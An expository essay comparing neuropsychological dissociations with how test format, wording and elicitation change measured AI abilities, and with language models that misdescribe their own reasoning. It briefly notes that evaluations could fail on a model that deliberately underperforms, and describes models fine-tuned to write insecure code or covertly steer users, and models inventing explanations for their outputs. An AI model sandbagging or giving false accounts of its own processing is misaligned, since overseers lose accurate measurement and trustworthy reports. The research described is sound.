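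A.C. could also turn his hand to match the slot in a rotating disc without errors, the kind of task D.F. does badly, so his difficulty with shape did not include the same loss of orientation. Comparing him with D.F. is harder still because the only MRI scan of his brain dates from 18 days after his cardiac arrest, when swelling may have made the damage look more extensive than it was. Doctors later implanted a defibrillator that ruled out further MRI scans.

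### Healthy people and the Ebbinghaus illusion

The two-streams account also makes predictions about undamaged brains. In 1986 Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc had people reach for a target and moved it while their eyes were jumping towards it, so they did not notice the move. Their hands still went to the new position, and they were unaware of correcting their reach. This is good evidence that vision can guide a movement without the person's awareness, but it does not show that perception and action use different measurements of the target.

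Illusions seemed to offer a way to show that. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks smaller when surrounded by large circles and larger when surrounded by small ones. Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale reported in 1995 that the circles clearly affected which disc people judged to be larger, but had much less effect on how wide they opened their hand to pick it up. This became the best-known evidence that grasping resists visual illusions.

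Volker Franz and colleagues objected in 2000 that the two tests were not matched. In the perceptual test, people compared two discs, one surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones, so they had to consider both sets of circles at once. In the grasping test, they reached for only one disc. Franz and colleagues found that comparing the two discs directly produced a bigger illusion than the sum of the effects measured separately for each set of circles. When people judged one disc at a time against a disc with no circles around it, the illusion affected their judgements and their grip by about the same amount.

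Goodale's side also argued that any effect on the grip could come from obstacle avoidance. The circles are close to where the fingers land, so people may open their hand differently to avoid them. Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested this in 2016 in a preregistered study of 144 people in four laboratories. They repeated the earlier experiments that had suggested obstacle avoidance and added new conditions. The illusion did affect grasping, and obstacle avoidance could not explain the effect. Whitwell and Goodale criticised the study in a commentary, and Kopiske and colleagues replied, but the large sample makes it hard to maintain that grasping is immune to this illusion.

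Results with other illusions depend on how they are tested. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads pointing inwards or outwards change how long a line looks. *Delayed grasping of a Müller-Lyer figure* (2001) found that the illusion affected people's grip much less than their size estimates when they could see throughout the reach. The effect on grip was substantially larger when they could not see during the movement, with or without a delay beforehand. People may therefore start with the wrong size and correct it as they watch their hand approach the object, which would not require a separate measurement of size for action.

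Experiments with illusions also fail to link the behaviour to the dorsal stream. Yann Coello and colleagues tested a patient with dorsal damage on both sides. If the dorsal stream makes actions resistant to illusions, her actions should have been as susceptible as her judgements. Instead, the Ebbinghaus-type illusion and two others affected her actions and judgements in the same way as they affected those of healthy people.

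### The version that survives

The strongest evidence for two streams still comes from patients. D.F. and J.S. can use an object's shape to guide the hand much better than they can perceive that shape, and R.V. had the opposite problem. A reasonable conclusion is that perceiving an object's shape and fitting the hand to it in an immediate reach depend on partly different brain areas, and that damage can impair one ability far more than the other. This conclusion would hold even if D.F.'s dorsal stream were damaged and illusions affected grasping.

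This claim is much narrower than the claim that one stream handles perception and the other action. The dorsal stream seems to contribute to some perceptual judgements, for example. In *A visual illusion that influences perception and action through the dorsal pathway*, de la Malla, Brenner and colleagues (2019) tested a man with extensive ventral damage who could not identify objects but could judge how fast they moved. A motion illusion affected both his judgements and his attempts to intercept moving objects as much as it affected those of healthy people.

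Action also seems to involve more than one pathway, and Pisella and colleagues proposed three in 2006. The first runs through the top of the parietal lobe and controls immediate movements, which optic ataxia disrupts. The second runs from the ventral stream to the front of the brain, bypassing the parietal lobe, and controls delayed or displaced actions, such as miming a grasp or turning a card beside a slot. The third runs through the lower parietal lobe and handles complex planning. This scheme explains why I.G. can mime a grasp that she cannot make, and why D.F. usually cannot mime one. It also keeps much of Goodale and Milner's proposal, since D.F.'s immediate grasps would still depend on her parietal lobe.

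Even three pathways are a simplification. Rossetti and colleagues cite a well-known map of the monkey brain with more than 30 visual areas and over 300 two-way connections, and they prefer to describe gradients rather than sharp divisions. A better test of the remaining claim would compare someone like J.S. with someone like R.V. on the same shapes, both when looking straight at the shapes and when looking away.

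## How test format changes the measured ability of AI models

Like D.F., AI models can fail one test and pass another that seems to require the same knowledge. Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers who compare machines with healthy adults should treat the machines as they treat infants, chimpanzees and neurological patients. Before deciding that a machine lacks an ability, they should check whether an incidental feature of the test kept the machine from showing it.

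Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They may drop things only because they have poor control of their hands. A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak English, but they may only lack the vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

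Firestone applies the same reasoning to programs that recognise images. One kind of program confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the program more often than chance. Other differences between people and programs remained under fairer tests. Nine image-recognition networks of the time could learn to tell whether two shapes touched, but they were at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, which people find very easy. People and networks had the same two possible answers, so a restricted list of labels could not explain the failure.

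Andrew Lampinen pointed out in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2023) that experimenters give people instructions and practice but often test models with neither, which gives people an advantage when the two are compared. Models had seemed worse than people at handling clauses nested inside other clauses. When Lampinen first showed the models a few examples, the largest ones did at least as well as people had. The examples may have taught the models something new, but practice may do the same for people.

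### One question scored in three ways

A language model takes in a text, called a prompt, and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and computes again. An evaluator can therefore score a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" in at least three ways:

- The model writes an answer, and a person or a program checks whether it is right.
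- The prompt lists the options as A, B and C, and the evaluator takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability.
- The prompt does not list the options. The evaluator computes how probable each one is as a continuation of the text and takes the most probable.

In this invented example, the methods disagree about the same model.

| Method | Probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | "a" 0.40, "Canberra" 0.25, "Sydney" 0.20 | writes "a planned city in the south-east", marked wrong |
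| Chosen letter | A (Sydney) 0.45, B (Canberra) 0.35, C (Melbourne) 0.20 | A, wrong |
| Probability of each answer | Canberra 0.25, Sydney 0.20, Melbourne 0.05 | Canberra, right |

The written answer is wrong because the most probable first word leads to a description instead of a name. An evaluator who compares only the three cities never sees this problem. To choose a letter, the model also has to connect each city with its letter, and it may favour A regardless of the question. The third method can give too much credit, since the model barely prefers Canberra to Sydney but gets the same mark as a model that is certain.

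When answers differ in length, evaluators must also decide whether to correct for it. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. Suppose the right answer is one token with a probability of 0.04, and a wrong answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15. The wrong answer's probability is 0.03, so the right answer scores higher. Many evaluators correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the wrong answer, this is the square root of 0.03, or about 0.17, which is higher than the right answer's 0.04.

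### Asking a model and measuring it

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested three versions of Flan-T5 and three models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. To find out whether a model follows English grammar, an experimenter can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. The experimenter can also quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The two tests use the same material and differ only in the request, as when amnesic patients completed word stems under two different instructions. The question also requires the model to report its own prediction, and models' reports about themselves can be wrong.

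Measuring a model's probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as asking the model questions. The results of the two methods also matched less closely as the task and the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's wrong answers to questions about grammar do not prove that it lacks the grammar. They suggested treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

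The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected this distinction for language models. He argued that people can recover from a grammatical slip if they have more time, but more time doesn't help a model, so its errors are failures of competence. Hu and Levy replied that models can correct some errors when the prompt includes examples or when they write out their reasoning before answering. That is a good reply, and models that reason at length before answering have made it stronger.

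In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Frank asked whether such demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they seem to hurt younger children more than older ones. They tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. In two tasks, they compared how well the models did when writing an answer and when choosing between fixed answers. One task used number patterns, and the other used trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The answer is $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first. In two other tasks, they compared the models' answers to questions about language with probabilities measured directly from the models.

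The less demanding method usually gave higher scores, and its advantage generally shrank as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for every task except the trick questions. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding methods. The size or stage of training at which a model seems to acquire an ability therefore depends partly on the test.

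### Letters or answers

Hu and Frank treated choosing between fixed answers as the less demanding format, but there are different ways to offer the choice, and none is best for every question. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They scored each benchmark once by the letter the model chose and once by the probability it assigned to each answer, without giving the models any examples. The table shows average accuracy on four of the benchmarks.

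| Benchmark | Task | Chosen letter | Probability of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | science questions | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | questions from 57 subjects | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a scene continues | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | choosing how to do a physical task | 60.3% | 78.0% |

In one example of the HellaSwag format, a man puts bread in a toaster and pushes the lever down, and the model has to choose what he does next. Language models are trained to predict what text comes next, and "takes out the toasted bread" follows naturally. When the models had to answer with the letter of an option, they scored 34.4 percent on HellaSwag, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. An evaluator who used only letter answers would have concluded that the models knew little about everyday events.

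Models score low on science questions in the answer-probability format partly because it does not show them the answer options. A question such as "Which option best describes a renewable energy source?" makes little sense without the options. Leaving them out changes the question, so the probabilities are not a pure measure of what a model knows.

Worked examples, Lampinen's remedy, helped the models most in their weaker format. Even with ten examples, however, the models often scored lower in that format than they did in the better one with no examples.

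Most of this evidence comes from fairly small open models, because companies often do not let outsiders see their models' probabilities. If the effect of format shrinks as models get larger, as Hu and Frank found, it is probably smaller in the strongest current models than the gaps in the table suggest.

### How dependable an ability is

Even with a fixed scoring method, a model may answer one wording of a question correctly and fail on another with the same meaning. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) define the accessibility of a question as the proportion of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. They tested more than 20 models on six benchmarks covering facts, mathematics, general knowledge and the use of software tools. One model wrote the alternative wordings, and others checked that the meaning had not changed. People agreed with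 these checks in about 97 percent of the cases they examined.

On 37 percent of MMLU questions, the typical model answered correctly in some wordings and wrongly in others. The figure was 55 percent on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and between 20 and 24 percent on the mathematics and tool benchmarks. It was only 6 percent on SimpleQA, because the models got most of its questions wrong in every wording.

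Models often pick tokens partly at random, so the same wording can also produce different answers. To separate this randomness from the effect of wording, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and collected five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 comparisons, answers differed more across wordings than across repeats of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time with the same wording and 17.2 percent with different wordings.

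Two models with the same average score can differ in how many questions they can answer and how reliably they answer them. Suppose that model A answers half of the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none, while model B answers every question correctly in half of its wordings. Both average 50 percent. If a randomly chosen question is asked in five randomly chosen wordings, model A has a 50 percent chance of getting at least one right and the same chance of getting all five right. For model B, the chances are about 97 percent and 3 percent.

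Real models show milder versions of this contrast. LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had almost the same average on MMLU, but LLaMA-3 did 10 points better when a model had to succeed on all five wordings, and LLaMA-3.1 did 9.3 points better when one success was enough. Faghih and colleagues found such reversals in about half of the 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages. Most were small, and both differences exceeded 2 points in only 11 pairs.

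### False beliefs and the word "thinks"

The wording of a question can also push a model towards a particular answer. In a false-belief test, a character puts an object in one place and somebody else moves it. The character should look in the original place if she was away during the move, and in the new place if she was watching. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 17 open models 192 versions of 12 such stories. Some versions ended with a phrase such as "thinks the book is in the", and others with one such as "goes to get the book from the". The researchers then compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two places as the next word.

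*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) expresses the same comparison as a logarithm, log₂(*p*(start)/*p*(end)). A value of 1 means the original place is twice as probable as the new one. Any value above 0 counts as choosing the original place, so a slight preference is scored the same as a strong one.

The table shows how often three sizes of one model, OLMo 2, were right after the main stage of their training.

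| Story | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character away, "thinks" | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Character away, "goes" | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Character watching, "thinks" | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Character watching, "goes" | 100% | 90% | 75% |

The 13-billion-parameter model made more use of what the character had seen when the wording was "goes" than when it was "thinks", even though "goes" gave it the lower false-belief score. With "thinks", it chose the original place in 94 percent of the stories in which the character was away and in 81 percent of those in which she was watching, a difference of only 13 points. With "goes", the figures were 54 and 10 percent, a difference of 44 points. Like unstudied words in a priming experiment, the stories in which she is watching show how often the model would give the answer anyway. The high score in the first row is therefore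 not enough on its own to show that the model understands false beliefs well.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people tend to say "thinks" when a belief may be false and "knows" when it is true, and that models learn this pattern from text. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open models, reports that "thinks" biases people in the same direction. To test the cause more directly, Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured how the internal activity of one OLMo 2 model differed between the two wordings. They then added this difference to the model's activity as it processed stories with "goes", and the model got more of the false-belief stories right and more of the others wrong. This is good evidence that the verb influences the answer, although it comes from 12 stories and two verbs.

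### Listing the moves or writing the program

The Tower of Hanoi, which once seemed to show that H.M. could learn a mental skill, was at the centre of a dispute about AI in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The models received the rules of the puzzle and had to list every move. A simulator checked the list, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

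To move *N* discs, the solver moves the *N* − 1 smaller discs out of the way, moves the largest disc, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *N* discs take 2^*N* − 1 moves. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five discs, but its accuracy fell to around zero by ten. The models also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although their output limits allowed more. The Apple researchers concluded that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity.

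*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen with Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author, argued that the test measured how much text a model could write. Some models' answers had included statements that the list was being cut short. The reply also noted that some versions of the Apple study's river-crossing puzzle had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models of the time could write one. He later described the reply as partly a joke and acknowledged mistakes in it, but its main arguments can be checked with simple arithmetic.

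The table assumes that each move takes about ten tokens to write and that a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

The models could write about 64,000 tokens, which was too few to list the moves for a Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. But the limit does not explain their failures with ten. Occasional slips could explain much of the drop in accuracy, because even a very small error rate makes a mistake likely somewhere in a long list. Slips would also explain why the models hardly improved when the Apple researchers gave them the procedure, since a model may slip while following a procedure it has already learned. Slips do not explain why the models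 wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list 31 moves for the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11.

Listing the moves tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without a mistake, while writing a program tests whether it can state the procedure. A model can write the program by recalling a solution found in many programming textbooks, so a correct program is weak evidence that the model could have worked out the solution. The Apple researchers showed a limit on what these models could carry out unaided, but the collapse in accuracy alone does not show that the models failed to understand the puzzle.

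Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system had solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The system asked a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for one move at a time, and repeated each request until one answer led the others by a set margin. The prompts included the strategy, and ordinary code kept track of the discs, so the result reflects the whole system, not the model alone. Agents that can write and run code can produce the list of moves more easily, with a short program.

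### Scores that are too high

A test can also make a model look more capable than it is if the model saw the questions during training, which researchers call contamination. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30 percent of the question's eight-word sequences. By this standard, 13.8 percent of the questions were contaminated. A model could have trained on these questions, but the result doesn't show that it did, or that its score rose as a result.

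Reddy M and Karmakar therefore also reworded 100 other questions and gave them to six models that are now old. One version described the key people or things instead of naming them, and the models got 54.5 percent of these questions right. The paper gives two averages for the original wording, 61.5 and 66.0 percent, so the drop was either 7 or 11.5 points. Some of the drop may have occurred because the models could no longer rely on memorisation, but they also had the extra step of working out what each description referred to.

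In another of Reddy M and Karmakar's results, the test format probably hid an ability. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got only 29 percent of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options. When they removed a word from each question, it never supplied the missing word, while the other five models did so at least half the time. They interpret this as an unusual kind of memorisation. More likely, their scoring program could not find R1's answers in its long output.

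An evaluation method can give a model hints about the answer. Lee and colleagues trained a program to choose the better format for each question. On WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, this raised the score of Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, from 53 to 81 percent. A related model more than ten times larger scored 71 percent with the same method. According to the paper, the program received the question, the options and "the index of the answer". If this means the correct answer, the program could learn to pick whichever format was likely to produce it. Someone who guessed at random twice on each question, and was credited if either guess was right, would score 75 percent on average. The gain is therefore doubtful evidence of a hidden ability, although the comparison between the two fixed formats does not have this problem.

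Other cues improve the look of an answer more than its content. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in two styles, as an exam that asked it to show its work and as an ordinary request. The exam style made the reasoning hundreds of characters longer, but the gains in accuracy were limited or inconsistent. When the task was to repair faulty code, the model more often put its answer in the required format, which an evaluator checking only the format would have recorded as an improvement, but the repairs were no better.

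### Tools, attempts and budget

Elicitation is the set of prompts, tools, training and attempts that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. For an agent, much of it happens in what van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, the code around the model that writes prompts, calls tools, tracks progress and calls the model again until it finishes the task. A score measures the model and the harness together, so changing either can change the score.

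Faghih and colleagues' evaluation shows how to report these conditions. They varied the wording but kept the instructions, tools, method of choosing tokens and scoring the same. They reported separately how often one attempt succeeded, how often at least one of five did, and how often all five did.

A model's measured success rate can vary widely with the number of attempts and whether one or all of them must succeed. Suppose a model succeeds with 4 of 10 equivalent wordings of a task. One attempt with a random wording has a 40 percent chance of success. If the model tries two different wordings, there are 45 possible pairs. Both wordings succeed in 6 pairs and both fail in 15, so the model has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once and a 13 percent chance of succeeding twice. A reader given only one of these figures, without the number of attempts, would learn little about the model.

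The figure that matters depends on whether anybody can recognise a correct answer. A programmer who can run automatic checks on code can keep prompting the model until the code passes, so one success is enough. If nobody checks the output, the model has to be right whichever wording the user chooses.

On a benchmark that tests whether models call software tools correctly, Qwen-3 1.7B and GPT-5.4-Mini had nearly the same average score. Qwen was 6.8 points better when one success in five was enough, and GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points better when all five had to succeed. For requests that each model could solve in at least one wording, Qwen needed an average of 1.92 attempts, 28 percent more than GPT-5.4-Mini's 1.50. Qwen could therefore handle more requests when allowed to retry, but the extra attempts take more time and computation.

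Stronger elicitation does not always make an ability more dependable. When Faghih and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on the standard wording of MMLU questions rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording fell by 4.4 points. All of these methods also assume that the model performs as well as it can, so they could fail on a model that deliberately underperforms.

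Measuring dependability need not take more attempts than an ordinary evaluation, because evaluators can test two wordings of half the questions instead of one wording of all of them. Faghih and colleagues found that, on five of the six benchmarks, the two-wording test estimated a model's average across wordings about as precisely as an ordinary run estimates its accuracy.

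## Language models that do a task and misdescribe how they did it

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, can add 36 and 59 correctly. If someone asks how it got 95, it describes the method children learn at school. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculation inside the model and found a different method (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Unlike E.P., who had no explanation for his correct choices, the model gave a clear explanation, but it did not match what the researchers found.

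### Two paths to 95

The researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit.

| | Path for the size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a number near 36 and a number near 60 | a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 |
| Result | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so an estimate within 4 of the true sum is always close enough to identify it. This method needs no carrying, because an estimate based on the whole numbers already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

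The researchers had the model answer in one word and then asked it how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the one-word answer too and found the same two paths. The reply is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 with the 9, but neither path includes a carry.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by having its parameters adjusted until its answers were right. That adjustment did not require the model's method to match its explanation.

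H.M.'s answer about who had packed his suitcase was similarly plausible and wrong. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) also compare the model's answer to the explanations people invent for their own behaviour. They make another comparison, to visual illusions that affect people's reports but not their movements, but it is weaker because of the large Ebbinghaus study.

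### How far to trust the tracing

Single units in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so the model's calculations are hard to follow. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the model, made up of 30 million components called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much the active features contributed to one another and to the answer, and kept the strongest connections.

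The replacement only approximates the real model, and it does not explain attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of the text to another. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

To check the results, they changed features in the real model. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal article. The article was in volume 36, and adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps to set the last digit. The evidence that the model does not carry is weaker, because a method that captures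 only part of the calculation could have missed a carrying step.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for evidence that Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, carries when it adds. A simple classifier could predict from the model's internal activity whether a column received a carry, but it may have succeeded only because the digits that determine the carry were present. Dalton then swapped parts of this activity between sums that differed in the carry, to see whether the answer changed to match. On 64 pairs of sums, one method produced the expected answer 12.5 percent of the time in the fully trained model, and another never did. Dalton describes the evidence from Claude as suggestive but not definitive.

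Researchers have found other methods in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with circular representations. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models look only one digit ahead for a carry. This usually works for two numbers but can fail. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry into the hundreds depends on the units, two digits ahead.

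Adding longer numbers is also a behavioural test of whether a model has learned to carry, because someone who knows how to carry can add numbers of any length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a small Llama model trained on arithmetic collapsed when the numbers had more digits than those it was trained on. The model may also have had trouble representing the longer numbers, so this result alone does not show that it had failed to learn to carry.

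A description of carrying can be accurate if the model writes it before the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its answer first, so its explanation could not have affected the answer. Dalton also had Olmo write out its steps before answering. This made the fully trained model 6.2 percentage points more accurate, and its written steps also helped earlier versions of the model. Blocking the model's access to statements about carries changed its later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements did. The model therefore used those statements to reach its answer, though other internal processes may also have contributed.

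### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Models can also explain something correctly and then fail to do it. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The table shows how often they failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

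| Task | Published rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for the first task is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing would score 1.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Somebody who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that a model understands the concept.

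This argument depends on how well people who can define a concept can use it, which the researchers did not measure. They give examples of mistakes that they think no such person would make. But many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one, so a 40 percent failure rate is hard to interpret without human scores.

In another test, which needs no human comparison, they asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result fitted the concept. The models contradicted themselves about 11 percent of the time. The rate was about 32 percent for GPT-4o and 1.5 percent for o3-mini, a reasoning model. All of these models are now old.

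More recent results show that the gap between knowing and applying varies greatly with the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could recognise a character's mental state and use it to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4 percent of the time but answered only 27.5 percent of the applied questions correctly. On another, no model's gap exceeded 8.5 points, and helping the models closed some of the gap.

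*KLEAR* (2026) used Korean questions that required the same knowledge but made it increasingly difficult to apply. Across three models, failures to apply knowledge made up 37.3 percent of errors at the easiest level and 76.9 percent at the hardest. Eight models still scored between 62.7 and 94.3 percent at the hardest level when the researchers supplied the relevant knowledge, so lack of knowledge cannot explain all of their errors.

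### Reporting a habit learned in training

Some models can describe habits that nobody trained them to describe. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025, and Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used three of Betley's tasks with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. In one, they trained a model to choose gambles over guaranteed payments, then asked whether it preferred risk or safety. In another, the model learned to write insecure code, and in the third, it learned to get the user to say a particular word without using that word.

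The table shows how often the models' descriptions matched their training when the researchers had adjusted only a small part of one layer.

| Trained habit | Matching descriptions |
|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 56% |

Unlike E.P., who learned a habit without being able to describe it, these models acquired both a habit and a description of it from the same training. But the description may not come from observing their own behaviour. Bozoukov and colleagues got almost the same results by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. A pattern that pushes a model towards risk could make it both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers.

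The models did not seem to have a general ability to describe themselves either. The patterns for risk and insecure code were unrelated, and using one in place of the other produced matching descriptions only 10 to 22 percent of the time. However, some evidence suggests that models have information about themselves that other models lack. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data.

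### Detecting an implanted concept

Researchers can test whether a model's report depends on its internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. Jack Lindsey, the addition study's lead author, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025). He recorded a model's internal activity just before it responded to a request to talk about a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an implanted thought.

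At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the pattern and named the concept on about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an implanted pattern, it never claimed to detect one. The patterns did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes cannot explain the result. In successful trials, it reported the implant before mentioning the concept, so it could not have worked out that something was wrong by reading its own answer.

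The model may still have invented the details, such as how the implanted thought felt. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. It normally answered that the word was an accident. Its judgement depended on its internal state, because it more often accepted the word as intended if Lindsey had also implanted the word's pattern in its earlier activity. But the reason it then gave for saying the word was made up.

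Later experiments support the detection result more strongly than the naming result. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect that something had changed even when they could not reliably say what. The models often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and concluded that the ability comes largely from the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

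Other kinds of training also affect whether a model reports an implanted concept. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in Lindsey's experiments, and versions trained not to refuse requests did better. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model directly to report implanted concepts, and it could then report some concepts that were not in its training.

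### Counting characters without reporting the count

The closest parallel to the patients is a July 2026 experiment by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model used information that was absent from the part of its activity that supports reports. In their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they identified patterns of activity that, averaged over many contexts, make a model more likely to say a particular word at some point. They call the set of these patterns the J-space, and it accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in a layer's activity.

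Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of similar length. When the model continued a passage, it broke the lines in about the right place. This requires some measure of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there, and in one example the model answered 46. They then replaced any number in the forties in the J-space with the matching number in the sixties. The answer changed to 65, but the same replacement did not affect where the model broke the lines. The pattern was similar across 11 passages.

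This is stronger evidence than the addition example because the researchers changed the report without changing the performance. But the model could report the length when asked, so it had no deficit. It is more like the typists, who could still place some of the keys, than like D.F.

### No healthy control

Himmelbach and colleagues compared D.F.'s posting with that of 20 healthy people. Researchers have no equivalent group of models to show how well GPT-4o should write rhymes. People are an imperfect substitute because they learned differently, and another model may differ in size, training data and much else. Neuropsychologists also assume that healthy people share the same basic arrangement, but researchers cannot assume this of models, so the paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not exist in Llama.

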